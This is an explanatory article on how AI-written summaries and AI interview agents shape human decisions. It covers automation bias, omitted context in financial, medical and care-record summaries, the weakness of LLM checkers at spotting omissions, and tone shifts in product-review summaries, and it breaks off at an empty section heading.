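# How AI-written summaries and AI agents change human decisions

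## AI summaries and agents as inputs to a decision

AI-prepared decision inputs are summaries, answers and interview records that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces and a person uses to make a decision. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can write and hold conversations. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how this material changes people's decisions. Most of their studies are experiments in which some people get the original material, others get the AI's version, and the researchers compare the two groups' decisions.

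In Britain, an official deciding an asylum claim may have to read an interview transcript of 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that uses an LLM to condense the transcript into a short summary. Home Office minister Alex Norris stated in the parliamentary answer *Asylum* (2026) that officials must still read all the evidence before they decide. A recruiter may judge an applicant from the record of a job interview conducted by an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, and the agents relevant here mostly do so by talking or writing to people. Both the official and the recruiter keep the final decision, an arrangement called "human in the loop". But the official starts from points an LLM selected, and the recruiter has answers only to the questions the agent asked.

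Most people encounter AI summaries at the top of search results. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the company's AI Overviews, which answer a query in prose above the links, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. Eddy (2026) reported in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults come across AI summaries in search at least sometimes. Fewer say they read them. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), 60% said they read the summaries, about 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure.

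### From source to decision

A decision input is any information that a person uses to reach a decision. The source is the original document, set of reviews or conversation that an AI summary condenses. The AI system and the reader come between the source and the decision, and the outcome can change at five points along the way.

The earliest is elicitation, meaning what gets asked. It matters most when an AI agent holds the conversation. An official can find what a summary left out by reading the transcript, but if an AI interviewer never asked an applicant why she left her last job, a recruiter won't find the answer in the transcript.

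A short summary of a 50-page document leaves most of it out, and the missing material may include a fact that would have changed the decision. Summaries can also contain statements that are not in the source. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared 98,020 individual claims from AI Overviews with the web pages cited for them. It found that 4.1% of the claims conflicted with those pages. Another 7.0% were not mentioned in the page text the researchers could retrieve, though some of these may be supported by text their software missed.

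The wording of a summary can change a decision even when the summary keeps every fact. For example, "the claimant could not name the month" and "the claimant gave the year but was unsure of the month" may describe the same interview answer, but they give different impressions of the claimant.

Placement includes both where the AI's text sits on the screen and whether it appears at all. Google's AI Overviews sit above the ordinary results, so a searcher sees the AI's answer before the pages it draws on. When Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026, an Overview appeared for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and for 9.5% of the rest. Two people looking for the same thing may therefore start from different inputs because only one of them typed a full question.

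The last step is whether the reader checks the source. A reader who opens it can undo a bad selection or a slanted phrase, so how often people do this matters a lot. In a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite, AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Readers who didn't click weren't necessarily misled, since the Overview may have been right, but any errors from earlier in the chain went uncorrected.

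### Inputs and recommendations

Much of the older research deals with recommendations, which give a score or a proposed verdict, such as "80% likely to repay" or "reject". Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and framed the problem entirely as over-reliance on automated recommendations. A summary or an interview record gives the decision-maker information without proposing a verdict.

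*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true or false. Some of them saw an AI's estimate, *x*, of the probability that the statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 90% of statements with an estimate of 0.9 were true. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), which is 90% both at an estimate of 0.9, by answering "true", and at 0.1, by answering "false". This gave the researchers an exact benchmark for participants' accuracy. When the AI was confident, participants scored below the benchmark, so they would have done better by following the estimate.

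A summary of an asylum interview offers no such benchmark because it contains no recommendation to follow. To learn whether the summary changed a decision, a researcher has to find out what similar officials would have decided from the full transcript. Often nobody knows the right decision, so an experiment can show that the summary changed decisions but not whether it improved them.

Doubting a summary also helps a reader much less than doubting a score. A loan officer who distrusts a score can give it less weight and rely more on the applicant's file, but someone reading a summary can only recover an omitted fact by going back to the source. Findings about how much weight people give a machine's advice therefore apply poorly to summaries.

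Findings about attention should carry over better to summaries. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants put in less effort when the AI's estimate was confident, although in their task this only slightly reduced the quality of participants' own information. A reader who has a fluent summary has much the same reason to skip the transcript, and the temptation is presumably stronger when the transcript is 50 pages long.

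In practice, the two kinds of output overlap. Most people who read an AI Overview that answers "is this medicine safe in pregnancy?" treat it as a verdict. An interview summary that ends with "overall, a strong candidate" gives both information and a recommendation, so an experiment that uses such a summary tests their combined effect.

### Automation bias and the 1999 experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false prompt, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

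The idea comes from aviation, and its best-known test is the experiment in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the correct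 readings were on the same screen.

When Skitka asked the aided students how often the aid had announced events correctly, their average guess was about 81%, while the true figure was 94%. They followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, so blind faith does not explain the effect. In an interview with Aviation Today (2000), Skitka attributed much of it to saved effort. She said people take shortcuts, and relying on a computer that is usually right is an easy one. She and her colleagues also suggested that people make less effort when they share a task with others, and that they defer to anything that looks like an authority. A pilot who has not been following events closely may also doubt himself before he doubts the machine.

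Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed, so each failure did roughly four times as much harm as each success did good. If students had stayed equally watchful at any failure rate, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five. But this estimate comes from one laboratory task, and people might well be more careful with a less reliable aid. The results do show that an aid can help on average and still cause errors that people would not have made without it.

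Training seems to offer limited protection. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that imperfect automated aids lead to errors of both omission and commission. Complacency, a related problem in which people with several tasks stop monitoring the automated one, occurred in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

Omission is the more relevant error for someone reading a summary. A summary that leaves out the contradiction on page 37 is like an aid that gives no warning when a gauge enters the red zone. The students could check their gauges at a glance, but checking a summary requires reading the full document, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

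Two further terms describe outcomes. Over-reliance is following AI input when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or discounting AI input when it is right. Over-reliance was easy to identify in the 1999 experiment because the gauges were always right, so anyone who followed the aid against them made a mistake by any standard. It is harder to identify outside the laboratory, because a person who follows a system that is right 94% of the time may have made a reasonable decision even when the system turns out to be wrong.

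The two faults can occur together. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checkers gave confident AI estimates too little weight and also worked less hard because of them. They underweighted the estimates mainly because they put too much faith in their own information, rather than because they distrusted the AI. They responded to the AI's estimate itself about as much as they should have.

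### How to read the experiments

The strongest evidence comes from studies that randomly assign people to read either the source or the AI version, so that the two groups differ, apart from chance, only in what they read. The Home Office compared officials who had the summary tool with colleagues who did not, in two units it chose because they were available. It reports no random assignment, and the officials logged their own cases. Some of the time saving it found may reflect differences between the two groups of officials.

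When an experiment randomly assigns people to read either an AI summary or the full document, any effect combines the AI's choices with the shortness of the text. Researchers can separate the two by adding a third group that reads a human-written summary of the same length. Without that group, they can attribute the effect only to reading this summary instead of the source, and a human-written summary might have caused much of it too.

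A study's results can also depend on whether it records what people do or what they say they would do. Aviation Today recounts a trial in which professional pilots flew a simulator. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When a false fire message appeared, nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A survey alone would have suggested that they would leave it running. Shoppers' stated willingness to buy may likewise differ from what they buy, and managers' stated opinions of applicants may differ from whom they hire.

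Results come either in percentage points or as relative changes, and the two can sound very different. In the 1999 experiment, participants missed 41% of events with the aid and 3% without it, a rise of 38 percentage points, or nearly a fourteenfold increase. A relative change is hard to interpret without its starting point. The 38% drop in clicks from AI Overviews would mean 19 fewer clicks per hundred searches if 50 of those searches had led to a click before, and about four fewer if ten had. The Home Office reports that officials reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster with the asylum tool, a saving of 32%, which implies that the job took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it.

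Many outcomes have no natural unit. A reader's trust on a seven-point scale is one example, and two studies may use different scales. Researchers then often report an effect size called *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary within a group:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

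By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above 58% of the other group. That difference would be hard to notice in a single office but can add up over thousands of decisions.

Skitka's report gives enough figures to calculate *d* for two outcomes. On average, aided students missed 2.26 more of the six unannounced events than unaided students did. The variance within groups was 2.28, so the standard deviation was about 1.51 and *d* was about 1.5, a very large effect against the aid. For correct responses over all 100 events, the difference was 4.99 and the standard deviation was about 9.9, which gives a *d* of 0.5 in the aid's favour. Both values come from the same students in the same session, so a *d* is hard to interpret without knowing which outcome it measures.

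## What summaries leave out, and how often that reverses a decision

A summary loses context when it keeps the main claim but drops the caveats and comparisons that readers need to interpret it. Suppose a company reports that quarterly sales rose 12%, and later explains that most of the rise came from a single order that won't recur. A summary that includes only the first statement contains nothing false, but someone who reads it will think better of the company than someone who reads the full report.

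Summarisers working to a length limit tend to cut caveats before headline claims. For example, sales might have risen 12%, with most of the increase coming from one order. A summariser that ranks facts one at a time will probably rank the second fact lower, because it means little by itself, even if it matters more to the decision.

Accuracy tests don't catch omissions. For *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark for summarising scientific papers, two annotators compared 223 LLM-written statements with the papers they described. They rated 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. A summary made only of fully supported statements could still mislead by leaving out something important.

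*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists three observations behind the common view that LLMs have largely solved summarisation. People tend to prefer LLM summaries to human ones, LLM judges score them higher, and they contain fewer hallucinations (statements without a basis in the source). The paper disputes some of this evidence. For example, LLM judges can favour their own kind of output, and the usual hallucination counts include background that a human writer added on purpose. Even if all three observations are correct, they don't show whether a reader of the summary would make the same decision as a reader of the source.

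### Measuring reversed decisions

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. All came from large US companies in the S&P 100 and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. In the main test, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, condensed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of the original length.

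Two other LLMs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then played the investor. Each read a text and gave probabilities for three verdicts on the company's shares over the next quarter: "bear" (a loss of more than 5%), "bull" (a gain of more than 5%) and "neutral" (anything in between). The researchers told both models to use only the text, ran each reading three times, averaged the probabilities, and took the most likely verdict as the decision.

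The decision flip rate is the share of documents for which reading the summary leads to a different decision from reading the source:

flip rate = (documents whose top verdict changes) / (all documents)

This measure ignores any shift that leaves the top verdict in place. The researchers therefore also calculated the total variation distance (TVD), which adds up how far the probability of each possible verdict *v* moves and halves the sum:

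TVD = ½ × Σ |*p*_summary(*v*) − *p*_source(*v*)|

A TVD of 0 means that the summary left the probabilities unchanged, and the maximum is 1. Suppose a decider who has read the full filing gives bear, neutral and bull probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the summary changes them to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the TVD is half their sum, or 0.3. The verdict also flips from bull to neutral. A verdict can flip even when the TVD is small. If the probabilities are 0.20, 0.39 and 0.41 with the full filing and 0.20, 0.41 and 0.39 with the summary, the verdict flips but the TVD is only 0.02.

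Close calls like that one flip easily, and an LLM's answers also vary from one run to the next. To measure this variation, Lee and colleagues had the deciders reread the source without a summary. Rereading flipped 7.0% of the verdicts on filings, while the summaries flipped 31.5%. For earnings calls, the figures were 5.7% and 24.9%. Random variation therefore explains only a minority of the flips seen with summaries.

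To find what the summaries left out, the researchers used an LLM to split each document into single facts and label each one as headline, context or boilerplate. A context fact is one that changes how to read a headline fact, such as a comparison with last year or a warning that a gain is temporary. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings and 9% of those in the summaries.

To test whether the loss of context caused the flips, the researchers added the missing context facts to the summaries that had flipped a verdict and had the deciders read them again. This restored the original verdict in only 37% of the flipped filings. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16 to 19%, so about half of the recovery came from the context itself, and almost any extra text would have produced the rest.

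The earnings calls also suggest that loss of context is only part of the explanation. Calls are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 points. Most of the context survived, but the summaries still flipped a quarter of the verdicts. Restoring context also produced a much weaker result here. It recovered 33% of flips, compared with 19 to 27% for the placebo facts.

Part of the remainder seems to depend on which LLM writes the summary. Lee and colleagues compared four summarisers and found that some made verdicts more bearish and others more bullish. Any two led to the same verdict on only about 75% of documents. Some of that disagreement is random variation that rereading also produces, but an investment firm that switches summarising models may also change its decisions without knowing it.

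All of these deciders were models, and nobody has shown that human analysts would reverse their decisions at the same rate. The 31.5% figure could well be too high for experienced readers, because the deciders were told to ignore outside knowledge, which made them unusually dependent on the text. An analyst who knows the company might notice that a growth figure lacks a comparison and look for it, though a hurried one might not. The figure could also be too low for people who skim, since the deciders read all 20 points every time.

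The paper's only evidence on whether the flips made decisions worse comes from a commercial product that forecasts share returns. The researchers measured how well its predictions ranked companies by their actual returns in the following quarter. The relative changes they report imply that the ranking was about 12% worse with ordinary summaries than with the full documents. The paper gives no absolute figures for this test, so it's hard to say how much money the difference would be worth.

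### Keeping the context

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies, all with the same limit of 20 points. One added a context instruction to keep the comparison or caveat that gives each number its meaning. Another used an LLM to merge the summaries of two different models. In the most elaborate, an audit, two models each wrote a summary under the context instruction. An AI agent then looked for differences between them, searched the source for the relevant passages, and chose the summary that the source supported better. The figures below are averages over the two deciders.

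| What the deciders read | Flips, filings | TVD, filings | Flips, calls | TVD, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source a second time | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
| Ordinary summary | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |
| Merged summary from two models | 25.6% | 0.121 | 21.7% | 0.114 |
| Summary with the context instruction | 21.2% | 0.096 | 22.1% | 0.111 |
| Summary chosen by the audit | 19.5% | 0.096 | 19.9% | 0.106 |

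One of the earnings calls, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, shows how the audit works. Management described Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as an opportunity it could not yet quantify, and warned that it could not rule out further charges on older programmes. One summary read "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside" and left out the warning. The other kept both qualifications. The first summary led the Gemini decider to a verdict of "bull". The second, which the agent chose, led it to a neutral verdict, as the full transcript did.

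The agent could only choose between the summaries, because letting it edit them had made the results worse in early trials. The agent's benefit over the context instruction alone was small enough to be chance. When the researchers repeated the filings test with five possible verdicts instead of three, the instruction alone did slightly better than the audit, with 18.7% of verdicts flipped, against 21.3%. The instruction is therefore more efficient, since it needs only one model and one pass and achieved most of the improvement for filings. For earnings calls, its effect was small enough to be chance.

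It's less clear that the improvement came from context. The new prompt also told the summariser that another model would make a bear, neutral or bull judgment from its text, and that the summary should lead to the same judgment as the source. That instruction could have helped by making the summariser keep caveats or by making it get the overall tone right, and the experiment can't separate the two. The ordinary prompt required exactly one fact per bullet point and prohibited combining facts, which makes it awkward to attach a caveat to a result. Summaries written without that rule might have a flip rate below 31.5%.

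On a subset of 150 documents, the researchers varied the limit on summary length from 5 to 40 points. Longer summaries moved the probabilities less, but the flip rate stayed well above the rate for rereading. Even with the best method in the table, the flip rate for filings was nearly three times the rereading rate.

### What disappears from science summaries and care notes

The context that matters most in a scientific paper is often who took part, what dose they received and how long the study ran. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 LLM summaries with their source abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened findings by turning a statement about the participants into one about a whole category of people, the past tense into the present, or a description into a recommendation.

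One of the abstracts reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The weekly dose was 0.75 or 1.5 mg, and the drug had no effect on body mass index. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to prescribe the drug for several years.

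Broad conclusions of this kind appeared in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. When simply asked for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 included them in 89 of 100 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65, DeepSeek in 46, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 40 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31. Across all conditions, the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM versions. Summaries can be short without making this error, since the human experts mostly avoided it.

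Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 31 to 24. The context instruction in the financial study may have helped because it told the model to keep the comparison behind every number, whereas a general request for accuracy doesn't specify what to keep. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies used different models and texts.

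*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a possible cause of the broadening. LLMs rated sweeping scientific statements, such as "parental warmth is protective", more highly than ordinary readers did. A model that rates such statements as credible may be less likely to qualify them. The study measured ratings rather than summaries, so this link remains a hypothesis.

The percentages include some trivial changes, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted any move from past to present tense as a broadening. Few people would decide differently about coffee because a summary read "does not significantly increase" where the abstract had "did not result in significantly more". The percentages also may not hold for current models, because the researchers tested their newest model in March 2025 and every model they tested has since had successors. The financial study shows that a model from 2026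 still drops qualifiers under a tight limit, but it doesn't show how often current models overgeneralise science.

What a summary leaves out can also depend on whom the text describes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from the records of a London local authority. He used an LLM to make a second version of each in which only the person's gender differed, and had four models summarise both. This comparison doesn't require a judgement about what a good summary would contain, because any systematic difference between the two summaries must come from the summariser.

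Gemma, a small Google model from 2024, played down women's needs in its summaries. It used the word "complex", often about a person's medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" referred to men. In one pair of summaries, based on records identical except for gender, Gemma wrote that the man had received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and that the woman had "subsequent health complications". To check whether the model was inventing illnesses for men, Rickman searched for 54 medical terms. Across all the models, he found only 18 cases, out of nearly 1.6 million opportunities, in which a summary contained a term missing from the record. The difference therefore came mainly from what the women's summaries left out.

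Llama 3, a Meta model of similar size from the same year, showed no significant gender difference on any of Rickman's measures. LLM summaries therefore don't have to show this kind of bias, though a council can't assume that its own system is free of it. The average gap in Gemma was modest, with about 5% more words about physical health for men. Some of Gemma's summaries also showed a framing shift, or change of tone, such as describing women as managing well "despite" their impairments. Rickman did not test whether care managers allocate services differently after reading such summaries. Because councils allocate care according to need, a summary that turns three diagnoses into "complications" could plausibly delay help, but the size of that effect is unknown.

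### Omissions and inventions

Medicine has the most data on how omissions compare with hallucinations. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of patient charts. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times, and 71 comments were positive. One physician noted that a summary didn't mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the summarised notes.

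The tool in that study used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could take in only a few notes at a time. Physicians complained about this limit 27 times. Current models can read far longer records, so some of those omissions would not occur now.

Other clinical studies mostly also find omissions more common than hallucinations, though the gap varies a lot. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that 47% of 100 GPT-4 summaries omitted relevant information and 42% contained hallucinations. Many of the hallucinations arose because the model filled in passages that the researchers had blacked out for privacy. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.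 Hallucinations can still be the more dangerous error, since the clinicians judged 44% of them serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, staff at a Japanese hospital counted 19 hallucinations but only one omission. The ratio of hallucinations to omissions evidently depends on the system and the task, and probably also on how strictly reviewers define an omission.

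Omissions are hard to define because a missing fact counts as an error only if someone thinks it belonged in the summary. The reviewers in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* complained about missing laboratory tests and examination findings, but they also praised the summaries for filtering out unimportant talk. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* examined tools that write up a consultation from a recording. These tools most often left out the patient's social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms the patient had reported. A busy specialist might prefer a summary without the first two, but a family doctor deciding whether a patient can cope at home would want them.

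The most recent of these studies, *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer model and still found many omissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 hospital stays, and software flagged ten possible omissions in each summary. Two clinicians then judged them independently. On average, at least one clinician considered 5.6 of the ten meaningful, and both considered 2.8 meaningful, so the count depends heavily on the judge. The clinicians also saw only suspected omissions, each with an LLM-written explanation, which may have made them more inclined to agree that the omissions mattered. Still, 24 of the 25 summaries lacked at least one fact that both clinicians wanted.

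Human writers omit things too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger of the two sets of notes, missing facts were the most common kind. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases, and one of its strengths in those cases was that it did not omit important information. A high omission rate in AI summaries is a reason to check them, but it doesn't show that human summaries would have been more complete.

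Xu and colleagues put the share of unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews at 11.0%, counting both claims that conflict with the cited pages and claims that those pages don't mention. They call the second kind "omission" and say it is the most common failure. For example, one Overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available from the ticket seller AXS, which none of its cited pages named. In a clinical study, that would count as a possible hallucination, and "omission" would mean that the summary left out something in its source. Omission figures for search summaries and clinical summaries therefore can't be compared directly.

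The researchers did not retrieve the social media posts and videos that some Overviews cited. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in those Overviews, the total would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, since the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Health had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at 94.8%.

These figures, from spring 2026, do not measure how much context the Overviews left out. Xu and colleagues took the claims in each Overview and looked for them in the cited pages, so their method would not detect anything the Overview omitted. An Overview could score 100% even if it left out a cited page's warning that a medicine is unsafe with alcohol.

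### Why automated checkers miss omissions

The same limitation affects the software that companies use to check summaries. Reading every summary against its source is too much work for people, so developers often give both texts to a second LLM and ask it to find problems. The LLM can find invented facts by searching the source for each statement in the summary. A summary with 20 statements needs 20 searches, and each has a fairly clear answer. Missing facts are harder to find because the LLM has to go through the whole source, decide which facts matter and search the summary for each one. The hospital records that Lin and colleagues used contained about 580 sentences per stay.

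Deciding which details matter is hard. Two advanced LLMs that Fox and colleagues asked to grade the importance of the same clinical details agreed only slightly more often than chance. Agreement was much higher with written grading rules, but the researchers had also changed the pair of models and some of the details.

Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM checkers detect missing facts as well as they detect added or altered ones. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error in one of the notes. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and a new or altered fact in 202. They then tested eight versions of an LLM checker, which should score the flawed note below the correct one. Guessing would get this right half the time. The checkers ranked the notes correctly in 79 to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in 50 to 63% of pairs with a missing fact.

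The checkers did even worse without a correct version of the note for comparison, which they wouldn't have in practice. The checker that had done best of the eight in the paired test flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the perfect ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A checker based on a Gemini model did better, flagging about 20% of the notes with omissions with few false alarms, but it too was much better at finding added facts. The lead author works at Composo, a company that runs such checkers, so the finding reflects poorly on his own industry.

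Part of the problem may come from how LLMs process text. They use a mechanism called attention, which relates pieces of text to one another, and a gap contains no text to relate to. *AbsenceBench*, an earlier test that Fox and colleagues cite, gives this explanation for a similar result outside medicine. The models in that test scored far lower at detecting deletions than insertions, even though they had the original and edited documents side by side, which should have made omissions easy to spot.

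Lost context is even harder to detect, because a checker may find the main claim in the source and stop there. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of how well LLMs turn research into policy briefs, leading models often marked overstated claims as fully supported and gave little weight to qualifiers in the paper. If developers tune their summarisers to satisfy checkers like these, the summaries will probably contain fewer invented claims but still omit about as many caveats.

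Rewording the checker's instructions or asking it several times brought no usable improvement in Fox and colleagues' tests. Splitting the task into two steps did help. The checker first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note, so it answers a series of specific questions instead of the vague "is anything missing?" The audit in the financial study is similar in that the agent can search for a particular claim when two summaries differ, but this doesn't help it find a caveat that both summaries dropped.

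Lin and colleagues used a different method to find omissions. They trained a small model on 3,500 past hospital stays to predict which sentences in a record a clinician would have put in the summary, then had an LLM check only the 100 most likely sentences. This costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary. Of the omissions the method proposed, 56% were confirmed by at least one clinician, compared with 33% when an LLM judged importance instead. Nobody counted how many omissions the method missed.

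Fox and colleagues measured how often two methods of checking clinical notes missed omissions. The method that was better at finding them flagged only 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, and it also flagged 6.2% of the correct notes. Both methods did badly when the missing fact still appeared under another heading. Such repetition is common, and about a third of the facts in the correct notes appeared in more than one place. A doctor who reads only the section where the fact should have been would still miss it.

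## How a summary's tone and position sway shoppers and searchers

Most of the evidence on framing shifts (changes in tone) and summary placement comes from shopping and search, where people often decide quickly and the stakes are usually low.

### Measuring a change of tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six LLMs summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. The framing shift rate is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's:

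framing shift rate = (summaries with a different label from their source) / (all summaries)

On average, the models changed the label 26.42% of the time, but the rate varied widely. Llama-3-8B changed it for 14.5% of the reviews, and Qwen3-4B for 45.9% of the interviews. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered only four of the models and averaged 21.86%. The whole increase came from adding Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the two newest models, so newer models aren't obviously better at keeping the tone, though all six are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

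Some of these shifts are probably labelling errors. When the researchers checked GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, its ratings matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. Mixed texts are especially hard to label. In one example, a customer praised a Samsung tablet's apps, complained about its storage and battery, and said they were returning it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary kept the main complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the pair counts as a framing shift, although many readers would call the summary fair.

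One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that a slight change of tone can be reasonable editorial judgement, and that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they couldn't say whether LLMs do worse than people, but argued that a summary of a customer's review should keep the customer's judgement, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The editor accepted the point about reviews but rejected the one about interviews, because if every part mattered equally there would be no point in summarising.

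The researchers also measured how often summaries gave too much weight to the start of a text. They split each source into thirds and compared the summary with each third using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A summary counted as over-weighting the start if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third. This happened in 10.12% of cases.

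A summary that gives too much weight to the start of a review could also change its tone, for example when the review opens with praise and ends with a complaint. But the 0.05 cutoff is a rule of thumb, as the researchers acknowledge, and the score leaves out the final third of the review. People also often open a review with their overall verdict, and a good summary of such a review should resemble the opening more than the middle.

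### The purchase experiment

To test whether a change of tone affects decisions, the researchers asked 70 people about products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants read either neutral or negative original reviews, or LLM summaries that had wrongly made such reviews positive. They chose the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and in 52.3% after reading an original review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

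After reading a summary, people were 60% more likely to choose the product, an increase of about 31 percentage points, or 32 if both figures are rounded before subtracting. The paper's abstract and UC San Diego's article *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* both report this percentage-point gap as "32% more likely" to buy.

The researchers picked examples with extreme changes of tone, so this result doesn't estimate the effect of an average summary. For each of the four models reported in the earlier version of the paper, only about 4% of the Amazon summaries went from neutral or negative to positive. The most common shift was from positive to neutral, in 6 to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* states that the models tend to lean positive, but the opposite was true for these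 reviews.

A 31-point effect that applied to 4% of summaries would raise purchases by just over one point on average. Summaries that tone down praise would presumably offset some of that. The effect could be much larger for a product with mostly lukewarm reviews, since only those reviews can turn positive when summarized.

Published accounts differ on what participants had to do. According to UC San Diego's article, they said whether they would buy each product. According to ScienceBlog, they chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, and only one of the two had a positively reframed review. If ScienceBlog's account is correct, 52% is about what random choice would produce, and the experiment shows which brand people preferred, not whether they wanted to buy anything.

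The researchers also found that people would pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading the reframed version, or $1.80 more for a $40 headlamp. A small change in what a product seems to be worth may be enough to decide a choice between similar products, which could explain why the reframing affected people's choices much more than the amount they would pay.

The statistical evidence is strong, but slightly weaker than it looks. The reported test statistic implies about 690 decisions, or roughly ten per person. The test treats these as independent, although decisions by the same person tend to be similar. A gap of 31 points would probably remain statistically significant in a test that accounted for this. A more serious problem is that the experiment compared full reviews with reframed summaries. No group read summaries that kept the original tone, so the experiment can't separate the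 effect of tone from that of a shorter, tidier text.

News coverage of the study also cited a 60% hallucination rate. That figure comes from a separate test in which the models judged whether political news stories were true, though Live Science's article describes them as hallucinating when asked about the products. The news stories dated from after the models' training, so the models had little chance of knowing whether they were true.

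### Attempts to preserve the tone

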